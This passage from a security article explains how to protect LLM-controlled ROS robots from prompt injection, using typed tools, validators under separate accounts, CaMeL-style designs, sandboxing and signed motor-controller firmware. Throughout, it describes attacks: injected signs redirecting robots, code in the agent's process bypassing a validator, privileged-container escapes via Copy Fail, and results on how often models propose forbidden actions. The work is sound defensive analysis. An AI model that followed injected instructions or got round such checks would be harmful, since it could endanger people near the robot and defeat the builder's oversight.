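| Publish any ROS message | A topic and a message | Drive the wheels, send false sensor readings, or trigger any node that acts on a message |
| Navigate to a named room | A name from the list | Send the robot to the wrong room, or back and forth until the battery is flat |

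*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar choice for an assistant that finds and sorts files on a computer. If the assistant has a shell, any file it reads could contain instructions that lead it to run an attacker's code. Limiting it to a few commands may not prevent this, because the arguments to those commands can become code.

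A generic publishing tool has no shell, but its safety still depends on every node that listens to the graph, including any that the builder adds later. On the Unitree Go2's network, for example, a single message could install Python code that later ran as root.

With the typed tool, the model supplies only a room name. The tool server looks up the room's coordinates in a file that the agent's account can't change, then sends the goal. The tool's description lists the allowed names, but a model can return something else, so the tool server has to reject any name that isn't on the list. If the builder leaves the landing at the top of the stairs off the list, injected text can't make this tool send the robot there.

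### ROSClaw's validator

A builder can also keep generic tools and put a validator in front of them, as Cardenas and colleagues did in ROSClaw, a plug-in for OpenClaw. Its eight tools publish to, subscribe to and list topics, call services, send action goals, read and write parameters, and fetch camera images.

ROSClaw surveys the ROS graph and gives the model a list of what it finds, but the list doesn't grant permission to use anything on it. Each time the model proposes a tool call, OpenClaw passes it to the validator, which checks it against an allowlist and a set of limits. If the validator refuses the call, the model receives the reason and can try something else. ROSClaw logs both refused and permitted calls.

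On a TurtleBot3, Cardenas and colleagues let the agent publish speeds, send navigation goals and read the camera, laser scanner and wheel-motion data. They disabled service calls and parameter writes. The validator rejected any speed command above 1.0 meter per second or 1.5 radians (about a quarter turn) per second.

They tested four models with ten adversarial prompts, such as demands for maximum speed, and repeated each prompt ten times. They also ran a smaller version of the test on two Unitree robots. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one blocked action.

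| Model | TurtleBot3 (100 prompts) | Unitree Go2 (50 prompts) | Unitree G1 (50 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

Cardenas and colleagues report that the validator blocked every action outside the policy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they scored the test using the validator's own decisions. A dangerous action that the validator wrongly allowed would not have counted as outside the policy. The more useful finding is that even the most cautious model proposed forbidden actions in about one prompt out of eleven, so the builder can't rely on the model to enforce the limits.

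A hijacked agent could still do harm with permitted actions, such as driving the TurtleBot3 off a step at 0.9 meters per second. Cardenas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to other software but offer an optional check that blocks forward motion within 35 centimeters of an obstacle. They say a builder could add forbidden zones to the validator.

They also compared ROSClaw with JPL's ROSA agent, using GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3. Both frameworks had the same allowlist and enforced speed limits, so the comparison doesn't show how ROSA behaves as distributed. In half the conditions, the model's instructions included the numerical limits.

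| Framework | Limits shown to the model | Ordinary tasks completed | Adversarial prompts with a blocked action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSClaw | Yes | 84.0% | 9% |
| ROSClaw | No | 82.5% | 12% |
| ROSA | Yes | 75.5% | 14% |
| ROSA | No | 73.0% | 22% |

Telling the model its limits takes one line of text and reduced the number of forbidden proposals in both frameworks. Cardenas and colleagues attribute the remaining difference between the frameworks to ROSClaw's tool descriptions and to error messages that help the model recover from a refusal. This explanation is plausible, but they developed ROSClaw themselves and compared the two frameworks on only one robot with one model.

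All the attacks in these tests were prompts from the user. Cardenas and colleagues did not test signs or documents with hidden instructions, or an attacker whose code was already running in the agent's process.

### Why the validator needs its own account

An attacker running code in the agent's process could easily bypass ROSClaw's validator, because the validator runs inside OpenClaw. The code could raise the speed limit in memory or skip the check. Cardenas and colleagues connected their robots through rosbridge, which doesn't authenticate clients, so the code could also open its own connection and publish speed commands without using the agent's tools. OpenClaw wouldn't run the validator, because there would be no tool call, and the commands wouldn't appear in the log.

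A malicious skill or an unsafe model file could put code in that process. Code in a different process is nearly as bad if it runs under the same account, since it can usually overwrite the validator's files, and the changes load at the next restart.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* found this weakness in all four agents it tested. Each enforced its file-access rules at the same privilege level at which it processed untrusted input. All 16 attacks in the study worked on OpenClaw, including one that changed the agent's configuration. That attack also worked on IronClaw, a reimplementation designed for security, but failed on NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a container and prevents the agent from changing its own settings.

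On the example robot, the agent runs under the *voice* account. The builder could run the validator and the navigation tool under a new account, *guard*. The agent would send a tool call to *guard* as data, and *guard* would check the call and send the navigation goal itself. *guard* shouldn't just return its decision to the agent, because a compromised agent could ignore a refusal.

This works only if the agent has no other way to move the robot. *guard* should be the only one of these accounts with SROS 2 permission to send navigation goals, and *voice* should not be able to connect to rosbridge. Neither *voice* nor *tools* should be able to change the validator's program, its allowlist or its log. If the robot also needs a tool that runs code, that tool should run under the *tools* account, not *guard*.

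An attacker who fully controls the agent's process can then send any number of calls, but the validator will pass on only the permitted ones. The attacker's remaining target is the validator, so it should be a small program that rejects anything it can't interpret. A hijacked agent can also repeat a permitted call endlessly, which is a good reason to limit the call rate.

### Permitted trips to the wrong room

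Even a well-placed validator will accept a trip to the wrong room if that room is on its list of allowed destinations. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera captures a notice saying that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The route to 103 is clear and the robot keeps to its speed limit, so it passes a physical safety check.

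They propose a second check of whether each action belongs to the mission. Before the robot sets off, the operator reviews and digitally signs a record of the robot, the package, the destination, the permitted area and the deadline. A program then compares each action with that record and tracks where each value came from. The robot can learn about an obstacle from text in the camera's view, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor can change the destination. Liu and colleagues recommend the same principle for robots in general, with a record of which actions each source may influence.

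Chepuri and Srivastava tested the idea with two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed an injected change of mission in 109 of 240 trials, and the program rejected all 109 of the resulting actions. That result was almost certain because the program makes a fixed comparison with a signed record. The test did not include a robot, a simulator or ROS 2, so it doesn't show how often the check would stop a legitimate delivery.

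Requiring a signature for each new mission would certainly stop some legitimate changes. For example, if Station 101 really is closed, the robot has to wait for someone to sign a new mission. The signature also gives no protection if the software that prepares the record chose the wrong package and the operator didn't notice.

### Asking a person

Many builders would rather have the agent ask for permission before each risky action. This depends on the person understanding each request and still paying attention after many of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, that most users can't judge a shell command, and that an attacker could probably make a harmful command look innocent. They add that actions are harder to review by voice than on a screen, which is a problem for a robot without a screen. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like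 Operating Systems* also warns of approval fatigue, but neither paper measures it.

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a measurement. They added an approval layer to OpenClaw and ran 47 attack scenarios on six models. The layer allowed known safe commands, then checked the rest for signs of danger, such as attempts to read keys or leave the agent's workspace. In the strict setting they used, calls rated medium or high risk had to wait for a person's approval, and the layer blocked them if nobody answered. It blocked the most dangerous calls by default.

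Without the layer, the share of attacks that failed ranged from 17% with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83% with Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the share ranged from 19% to 92%. The largest improvement was with GPT 5.3 Codex, where eight more attacks failed, but only one more failed with each of DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Shan and colleagues leave tests with real human operators to future work, so their results don't measure operator fatigue. They did find that the software often failed to recognize dangerous commands. It checked each call separately, so an attacker could split an attack into harmless-looking steps, and it missed some encoded commands. The software never showed the operator the calls it missed, so even an alert operator couldn't have refused them.

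Approval will probably work better for a few rare, typed actions. Most owners can answer "Unlock the front door?", and they won't be asked often enough to stop paying attention. The validator should generate the question from the values in the call, because a hijacked agent could describe the action falsely. Each approval should cover one call and expire soon after.

### Admitting tool servers

Connecting someone else's tool server can undo careful tool design, because a typical agent gives the model access to every tool the server lists. A new server might include a tool that deletes files. It might also include one with the same name as the trusted navigation tool, so that some calls go to the wrong server.

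*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes an extra check that needs no change to MCP's messages. The server's operator publishes a short signed statement of who runs the server and what sensitivity level of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the agent's software checks the signature against a list of trusted signers that the builder stored in advance. It also checks whether that signer may vouch for the stated level, and whether the level is high enough for the job.

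Each admitted server has an allowlist of tools the model can call, and the software refuses any other call before sending anything over the network. Metere's example is an agent that uses Google's Gmail server. Google publishes no such statement, so the operator registers the server by hand and permits certain tools for reading mail and writing drafts. If an injection gets the model to call a tool that deletes everything, the software blocks the call before it leaves the computer.

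The allowlist is probably the more useful part for a robot, which may have only two or three tool servers, all chosen by the builder. The signed statement covers the server's identity, not the wording of its tool descriptions, so the builder still needs to store a copy of the approved descriptions. A server that turns malicious can still misuse any tool it has permission to provide.

Metere, who works for Enclawed, the company that sells the software, reports that the software refused every forged statement and forbidden tool in tests with attacks written by a language model. By default, the software's open version only warns about a failed check, so a builder has to select the version that refuses. The check also assumes that the attacker has no code on the computer where it runs, which is another reason to run the check under a separate account.

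### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

The checks described so far assume that the model may already be following the attacker's instructions. Other designs try to keep outside text from influencing which tools the agent calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

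In the simplest design, the model turns a request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the result. The named-room tool can work this way, since the model doesn't need to see the result to send the robot to the kitchen. Another design lets the model see results but requires it to choose its sequence of actions first. If the plan is to go to the kitchen, take a picture and return, a poster in the kitchen can't add a trip to the laboratory, but it can still change the values the agent passes to its planned actions.

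CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this approach with two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never sees outside content. A quarantined model reads outside content and has no tools. Special software runs the program, records which values came from untrusted sources, and can apply a policy before each tool call.

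If someone asks a robot to deliver a parcel to the person named on the label, the privileged model might write a program that goes to the mailroom, has the quarantined model read the name, looks up that person's room and drives there. A malicious label could make the quarantined model return the wrong name, which would send the robot to the wrong room. It couldn't make the robot unlock a door, because the program contains no such step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states formally that an injection in this kind of agent can't add a call, but can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

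A policy can catch some wrong answers, for example by forbidding trips to the laboratory when the destination came from a label. But it has to consider what influenced the program's choices as well as where its values came from. If the program contains the rule "if the sign reads closed, go to the laboratory", the destination comes from the trusted program and only the decision to go there comes from the sign. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar case, in which the software tracks private data correctly but leaks it through the program's choice of branch.

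*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on groups of agents that handled office tasks such as email and banking. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the 12.9% came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, though Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

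The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. One agent would correctly treat a web page as untrusted, then copy part of it into a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and using software to keep outside data out of the instructions. After that, no attack in their test succeeded.

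The protection made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write a program to handle results it hasn't seen, so each tool's description must specify exactly what the tool returns.

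A robot may lose more than that, because it has to respond to what it sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studied a comparable problem, an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model had to plan in advance for every likely situation. The average plan had about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, compared with four branches and five calls for office tasks. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked.

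Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker could steer an agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent had planned to close any cookie notice, so it clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's website. An attacker could exploit a robot's planned detour in the same way by putting up a false "corridor closed" sign.

Policies can't block harmful clicks by screen position, because a click at the same point might close a window or delete a file. Raw speed commands have the same problem, since moving forward at half a meter per second is harmless in a corridor but dangerous at the top of the stairs. A policy can check a typed tool call such as "go to the kitchen" because it means the same thing wherever the robot is.

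None of these measurements involved a robot. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which is a more serious gap on a robot than in an office. DARKNAVY attacked the G1 by speaking to it, and an agent that treats all speech as coming from its user would pass such an attack straight to the privileged model. The builder would still need to identify the speaker or make sure that the tools are safe for a stranger to use.

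### What narrow tools cost

Roboticists can fairly object that they installed a language model to handle requests nobody had planned for, and that a robot limited to visiting listed rooms could be controlled with buttons instead. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that fixed actions shift most of the work to whoever designs them and lose much of the benefit of a language model. ROSClaw's tests included open-ended requests such as "Do a little dance", which a robot with only a named-room tool could not carry out. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a suitable movement in 72% of trials of these open-ended tasks.

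However, typed tools preserve much of a model's flexibility, which lies in understanding people and combining actions. The model can still work out that "I left my mug where we had lunch" means the kitchen, then go there, look for the mug and report back. For dancing, the builder can add a tool that accepts a few slow movements within a small area and stops the robot after several seconds.

Generic tools also cause mistakes. Cardenas and colleagues found that 26% of failures in their ordinary tasks occurred because the model used the wrong kind of ROS communication, such as publishing a message when the robot expected an action goal. With a typed tool, the designer makes that choice in advance. This advantage will probably shrink as models improve, since Claude already chose correctly in 94% of the relevant tasks on the G1.

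Restricting an agent may take less work than the objection suggests. Moving ROSClaw to a different robot, including a new allowlist, took its developers 10 to 15 minutes. Typed tools take longer to write, but a builder can start with tools for users' most common requests and use the log of refused calls to decide what to add.

Some uses need general tools. In the ROS MCP Server's demonstration, Claude diagnosed an unfamiliar industrial robot by exploring its messages, and no one can write a typed tool for a fault they haven't foreseen. A technician can have general tools in a separate maintenance mode, with the robot secured, outside content kept away from the model, and the tools removed before the robot goes back to work around strangers.

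## Isolating the agent from the host and the motors

An attacker who already runs code inside the agent's process on the example robot can't change the validator from *voice*, because the validator runs under the *guard* account. But if they can become root, they can take over *guard* and everything else on the host. A builder can add several kinds of barrier against this, listed from weakest to strongest.

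| Barrier | What the agent still shares with the host | Delay and memory | Cameras and graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The whole kernel, the network and many readable files | Almost none | Work if the account has permission |
| System-call and file restrictions | The kernel, except for blocked functions | Almost none | Work if the rules allow them |
| Container | The kernel | Little delay; disk space for extra libraries | Work once the builder passes them in |
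| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Slower file and network operations; some extra memory | Some NVIDIA graphics processors, few other devices |
| Virtual machine | The processor and the software that runs the virtual machine | Slight delay; memory for a second operating system | Usually available to only one side at a time |
| Separate computer | A network cable | About a millisecond per message; another board to power and carry | Needs its own, or receives pictures over the cable |

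Delays of this size rarely matter to an agent, which may wait a second or more for the model's reply. Programs that can't tolerate a delay, such as the one that keeps a walking robot balanced, should stay outside the barrier anyway.

### Accounts and kernel restrictions

A separate account keeps the attacker out of other accounts' private files as long as the kernel enforces permissions correctly. But all accounts share that kernel, and a flaw in it can let a program running under any of them become root.

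The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, which Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found with AI-assisted analysis. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Copy Fail lets an ordinary account change four bytes of such a copy, even with read-only access to the file, and an attacker can use this to gain root.

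The flaw entered Linux in 2017 and affected most versions. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists it as exploited from 1 May 2026, the day after the university's notice. Corrected kernels include 6.12.85, 6.18.22 and 7.0. Robots often run a kernel that the maker of their computer board has modified, so an owner may have to wait for that maker to release the fix.

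A builder can reduce this exposure by limiting the agent's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. A kernel feature called seccomp blocks any call that isn't on a program's list of allowed calls. Seccomp can't check file names, so the builder also needs file rules. AppArmor, for example, can restrict a program to certain files even if the account it runs under could open others.

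Another Linux setting, no_new_privs, prevents a program from gaining rights by starting a more privileged one. This blocks sudo, even for an account that can use it without a password.

These restrictions add almost no runtime overhead, but they take time to write. If the list of permitted calls omits one that the agent needs only once a month, the agent will fail when it makes that call. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in any permitted call.

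### Containers

A container combines several of these restrictions. The security documentation for Docker, a common tool for running containers, describes the main parts. Namespaces give the program its own view of processes, files and the network, and control groups can limit its use of memory and processor time. Docker also removes many of root's powers, so root inside a container normally can't load code into the kernel.

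Control groups matter for safety on a robot because they can limit the agent's processor time. Without a limit, a hijacked agent could use so much that it delays the navigation software. Control groups don't stop anyone from reading or changing files.

Docker's default seccomp list blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker calls the list "moderately protective", since it has to suit a wide range of programs. After Copy Fail, the developers added a rule that stops containers from opening the kernel's cryptographic interface, which the attack uses. A robot with a faulty kernel can therefore have some protection if its version of Docker is new enough, but the rule came only after someone had found the flaw. An agent probably needs fewer calls than the default permits, but Docker advises against changing the list, so a builder who permits fewer should test the result carefully.

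Programs in a container run as ordinary processes on the host's kernel. This makes containers fast, but it also means an attacker could use Copy Fail to escape one. Docker warns that a container's default settings may leave it incompletely isolated, either on their own or in combination with a kernel flaw.

By default, root inside a Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host, so an attacker who is root in the container and escapes can be root on the host too. The builder can turn on a Docker feature that maps the container's root to an ordinary account on the host, and should in any case run the agent under an ordinary account inside the container.

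### How robot containers lose their isolation

Robot developers often give containers extra rights to get hardware and ROS working. *Setup ROS 2 with VSCode and Docker*, a community-contributed page in the ROS documentation, describes a development container that runs in privileged mode and has access to the host's network, process list and shared memory.

The *Dev Container Guide* for Nav2, a widely used ROS 2 navigation system, explains that such settings let DDS find nodes outside the container and exchange messages through shared memory, and that some graphics drivers and USB devices need them. It adds that developers can narrow the settings. Both guides are for programming and debugging, where convenience may justify the risk. A builder who copies the settings to a finished robot gives the same rights to anyone who hijacks the agent.

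Privileged mode weakens a container's isolation the most. Red Hat's *privileged flag container engines* explains that it starts a container without any further security restrictions. An older version of Docker's manual, quoted in Co-op Cloud's copy of the Docker code, warned that such a container can do almost everything the host can. An attacker who is root inside it can typically open the host's disk as a device and change any file. Privileged mode also turns off the seccomp list, including the rule added for Copy Fail. However, Red Hat notes that if an ordinary user runs the container software without root, privileged mode doesn't give the container more rights than that user has.

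**Host networking** removes only the network barrier, but a robot depends heavily on its network. Docker's *Host network driver* says that a container with this setting can reach services on the host as if it were a local program. A hijacked agent can therefore connect to rosbridge even if the builder has set it to accept connections only from the same computer. Datadog's *The host's network namespace should be hidden from containers* adds that the container may be able to reach D-Bus, which Linux programs use to send requests to background services, and perhaps shut the host down.

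A container on the host's network may also be able to send commands to the motors without going through ROS or having root access. Many robots connect their motor controllers by CAN bus, a type of wiring also used in cars, and Linux treats a CAN bus as a network interface.

**Mounted devices and folders** are only as safe as what the builder mounts. Passing in one camera exposes that camera and its driver, but the whole device folder can also expose the disk and the cable to the motors. In NVIDIA's *Isaac ROS Dev*, the development container and the host share the programmer's source folder, and both can edit its files. If a service on the robot later runs something from a shared folder as root, an attacker inside the container can plant a file there, which would be the same fault as in the G1's bashrunner.

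**Access to the container engine**, the program that starts and stops containers, is usually equivalent to root access on the host. Docker's engine runs as root by default, so anyone who controls it can start a container with the host's entire file system mounted inside and change any file.

On a typical installation, every account in the *docker* group can control the Docker daemon, and Tenable's *Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* warns that membership alone is enough to gain elevated rights. Seeed's *Isaac ROS Environment and Setup*, a hardware maker's guide to installing NVIDIA's robot software, adds the ordinary user to that group. If the agent later runs under the same account, its lack of root privileges gives little protection. A tool that restarts containers at the model's request carries the same risk unless it accepts only the names of containers the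 builder has already defined.

ROS programs don't always need these settings. The ROS documentation's *Running ROS 2 nodes in Docker* starts two nodes in separate containers without any of them, and NVIDIA's deployment example adds access only to the graphics processor. An agent should need even less access. If it sends its tool calls to *guard*, it doesn't have to join the DDS network, and a program outside the container can supply still images so the agent doesn't have to open the camera.

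### gVisor and virtual machines

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second, smaller kernel between a container and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program. It handles most of the container's system calls itself and makes a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally need one flaw to take over gVisor and another to get from there to root. The faulty code behind Copy Fail should be out of direct reach, because gVisor handles requests for network connections and files itself.

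The extra layer slows down programs that open many files or send many small messages, and programs that need unusual kernel features may not run at all. An agent that mostly exchanges text with a remote model should lose little speed. Hardware is a bigger difficulty because gVisor supports some NVIDIA graphics processors by passing requests to the driver on the host, which exposes that driver to the attacker again.

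A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and kernel. A program called a hypervisor runs it and uses features of the processor to keep its memory separate from the host's. An attacker who used Copy Fail inside the virtual machine would become root only there. To reach the host, they would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or in a virtual device, such as the simulated network card. Researchers find such flaws, but much less often than flaws in the Linux kernel.

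A careless setting can be as harmful as a flaw in the hypervisor. Docker's security documentation notes that nothing prevents someone from sharing the host's whole file system with a virtual machine.

The main drawback of running an agent in a virtual machine is the memory it needs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gave each agent a virtual machine with eight processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, which would be too much for many robots. An agent whose model runs elsewhere needs far less, perhaps a few hundred megabytes on a stripped-down system. It is easy to give a virtual machine control of a USB camera, but much harder to give it control of a graphics processor that shares a chip with the main processor, as on many robot boards.

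The same researchers restored each virtual machine to a saved clean state before every test. A robot could do this between jobs to remove any programs an attacker had planted. The agent's memory would need separate treatment, because resetting it would erase what the owner wanted the agent to remember, while keeping it could preserve an injected instruction.

### Requirements for tool servers

Because an MCP tool server can run any code that its developer puts in it, it needs a barrier as much as the agent does. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, propose that all tool servers run in containers or virtual machines with these restrictions:

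- The file system is read-only, except for folders where the server has a reason to write.
- The server can contact only the network addresses on an allowlist.
- Limits apply to its use of processor time, memory and disk space.
- It receives no passwords, keys or environment variables from the host.

The authors propose these measures, which the MCP standard does not require. When they wrote, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar programs started tool servers without a sandbox, so each server had all of the user's permissions. They also suggest running trusted servers locally and untrusted ones on remote, managed computers.

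The list suits a robot well if the builder keeps the allowlist narrow. A weather server needs to contact a weather service, but not rosbridge or the motor controllers. Errico and colleagues also warn that separating networks helps less when one agent can talk to servers on both sides, because a hijacked agent can carry data from one side to the other.

All three authors work for technology companies, and Ngiam's company, MintMCP, has an obvious interest in MCP security products. The paper treats an unnoticeable delay as a design goal but reports no measurements of the delay. Its requirements are ordinary security practice, but it doesn't test how well they would stop an attack.

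### A computer for the agent

The strongest arrangement runs the agent, its tools and any code the model writes on a separate small computer, connected to the main one by a network cable. An attacker who gains root on the agent's computer still has no account on the main computer.

When someone says "go to the kitchen", the agent's computer sends a short message with the room's name. *guard*, which now runs on the main computer, checks the message and sends the navigation goal as before. A firewall on the main computer rejects everything else from the agent's side, including DDS traffic, rosbridge connections and remote logins. The main computer can send camera pictures back, but the agent can't request changes to the camera or open it directly.

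If the G1 had been built this way, Laflamme's attack through the chat service would have given him only the chatbot, its microphone and the ability to request that the robot go to a listed room.

The separation fails if the computers share credentials. Developers sometimes store a login key for one computer on the other to move between them easily, and an attacker can use that key too. An attacker could also get across through the program that receives the goals, if it has a memory fault like the one in the G1's Wi-Fi program. That program should run under an ordinary account and reject any message that doesn't match a short, fixed format.

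A second computer adds cost, weight and power use, and someone has to keep both systems updated. The second computer can be a cheap board if the model runs on a provider's servers. In that case, only the agent's computer needs an Internet connection for everyday work, which makes the main computer harder to attack from outside. If the model runs on the robot, the agent's computer needs a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, and the navigation software may need another.

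### Limits in the motor controller

The host could still send a dangerous command because of a bug or an attack that didn't involve the agent. A motor controller with its own limits can reject that command. While the robot is working, the controller should accept speeds or joint positions and ignore everything else, including requests to change its settings. It can cap speed, acceleration and force, and stop the motors if commands stop arriving, since the host may have crashed.

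A timeout won't stop an attacker who keeps sending commands. The controller also has no map, so it can't lower the speed limit near stairs, but the builder can connect it directly to a bumper or a sensor that detects drops. An attacker with root access can't switch off a check that runs in a separate controller unless that controller accepts a command to disable it.

Pressing a hardwired stop button opens an electrical circuit, which makes a relay cut power to the motors without relying on software. Some robots have a similar-looking button that only sends a message to the host, and an attacker with root can make the host ignore that message.

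Cutting the power isn't safe for every robot. A wheeled robot with brakes that engage when the power fails will stop, but a walking robot may fall on someone, and an arm without brakes may drop what it is holding. These robots may need a controlled stop just before the power goes off. A hardware timer should cut the power even if the software never completes the stop.

The speed limit makes the stop button more effective by shortening the distance the robot travels after someone presses it. Suppose the brakes take 0.1 seconds to engage and then slow the robot by 1 meter per second every second. At speed *v*, the robot travels 0.1*v* + *v*²/2 meters before stopping. That is about 18 centimeters at 0.5 meters per second, but nearly 1.3 meters at 1.5 meters per second, far enough to hit a person standing a meter away.

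### Root and the controller's firmware

An attacker with root on the main computer can still defeat these limits if they can change the controller. Many controllers accept new firmware over the same cable that carries motor commands, so that the robot's maker can install updates without opening the case. The attacker could use that connection to install firmware without the limits. On some controllers the attacker wouldn't need new firmware, because the maximum speed is a setting that the host can change.

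To prevent this, the controller can require the maker's digital signature on new firmware and on changes to its limits. It should also refuse older signed versions, which may contain flaws the maker has since fixed. The signing key has to stay off the robot, like the SROS 2 certificate authority's key.

A physical switch inside the case is simpler. The controller accepts updates only while the switch is on, so a remote attacker can't install anything. But someone has to visit every robot to update it, so a company with thousands of robots will probably prefer signatures.

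A stop button that cuts motor power without going through the controller will still work after an attacker has replaced the firmware, but a button that the firmware has to read may not. A builder can find out which kind a robot has by tracing the wiring from the button to the motor supply.

### Whether isolation makes code execution acceptable

AI Now, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI, advises against letting any agent that reads untrusted data run arbitrary code. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf tested agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on a common task, checking someone else's code for security problems. Instructions hidden in the material led the agents to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite the products' safeguards.

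AI Now attributes this to the design of language models and doesn't expect improving the model to fix it. It also advises against letting an agent that reads untrusted data access its host or the host's configuration files, or inform safety-critical decisions. Taken literally, this could rule out the example robot even without a code-running tool, because the robot listens to strangers and moves among people. AI Now holds this view even when a human must approve the agent's actions.

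The case for isolation comes mostly from work that doesn't respond to AI Now directly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* agrees that models are unlikely to resist every injection in the foreseeable future, but draws a different conclusion. It argues that an agent's software should stay secure when the model misbehaves, just as an operating system has to stay secure when a user misbehaves. It also argues that established operating-system protections can reduce many of the risks, although some things that agents do remain insecure by design.

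Their tests included five attacks on the boundary between the agent and the host, such as stealing credentials and overwriting the agent's code. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, stopped none of them. Nanobot, a small agent that the researchers ran with its optional sandbox on, stopped all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four, and the researchers attribute the two successful attacks to minor mistakes.

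These results partly support both positions. Sandboxes stopped most of the attacks, but two of the three sandboxed agents still had a gap, and the researchers admit that secure configuration takes detailed knowledge of the system. The sandboxes also did little to prevent harm that didn't require access to the host. An attacker could trigger unauthorized messages and read another user's data on all four agents.

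AI Now's experiment is strong evidence against relying on the model or on the safeguards in those products. It is weaker evidence against isolation, because the published summary doesn't report an escape from a virtual machine or a separate computer.

For a robot, the answer should depend on what an attacker gains by running code. If the agent shares a computer with the navigation software and runs in a privileged container, AI Now's advice is sound, since one injected instruction could lead to root and control of the motors. The advice is harder to justify for an agent on a separate computer that holds no valuable keys and can send only room names. An attacker who controlled that agent's tool calls could already send the robot to any listed room. Running code wouldn't let them move it anywhere else, but it would give them a microphone and a computer on the owner's network, so the builder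 would still need to restrict which addresses that computer can contact.

A builder who can't add a second computer can leave out the code-running tool, which few household errands require.

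## Auditing a robot for remaining escalation paths

A robot can have narrow tools, separate accounts and a container around the agent, and still have an unnoticed route to root. On the G1, Laflamme got root by combining a program that saved uploaded files with another that ran scripts. An audit of a finished robot therefore has to trace how an attacker could move from one part to the next.

### Drawing the graph

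Security engineers use attack graphs to look for escalation paths. Each point on the graph is something an attacker might control, and each arrow is a way to get from one point to another. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) generates these graphs for applications made up of several language-model agents. An analyst enters facts about the application, such as which agent reads the user's request. Rules define what an attacker gains when several facts hold at once, and a program applies the rules to find every path to a harmful result.

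For a robot, one rule might be:

attacker chooses the file name + tool can write to the folder + root runs scripts from the folder → attacker has root

The attacker needs all three conditions, so the builder can break the path by removing any one of them.

Gandhi and colleagues also give each path a risk score, based partly on published success rates for attacks on the model. An auditor shouldn't use such a score to dismiss a path to root. Their database had only 44 records, and an attacker who fails can try again. It's safer to assume that an attacker can get the model to make any call its tools allow.

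A robot with a dozen tools is small enough to draw by hand:

1. List every input that a stranger can influence. Include services that accept network or Bluetooth messages without involving the model.
2. Draw an arrow from each input to the program that reads it, and from the agent to each tool it can call.
3. For each tool, note the account it runs under and whether a caller could make it run code or write files.
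4. Draw arrows from that account to everything it can change or command, including files, root helpers, the container engine and other computers.
5. If another program runs or loads any of those things, draw an arrow to that program's account and repeat step 4 from there.
6. When there are no more arrows to add, mark every path that reaches root.

The auditor should check these facts on the robot itself, in the configuration customers will receive. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) suggests tracing data to the parts of an agent that run shell commands, load skills, fetch web addresses, and write to memory or logs. It also warns that source code alone doesn't contain everything an auditor needs. For example, a tool server's code may not show which account the server will run under.

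*AgentLens* describes a program that draws a graph of an agent, marks its suspected weaknesses and existing safeguards, and then attacks along each path to see whether it works. On five coding agents, it found 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities. Goose had the most suspected weaknesses, 303, but only 12 distinct paths, so the number of weaknesses is a poor guide to the number of paths. In a separate test on OpenClaw, the program found only 15 of 20 known flaws, so even a careful graph can miss a path.

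### A threat model for a robot with a cloud model

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies a similar method to a ground robot whose planning software runs on a nearby computer, the edge server, which consults a language model in the cloud. The paper treats the model's output as untrusted advice, any of which might be unsafe.

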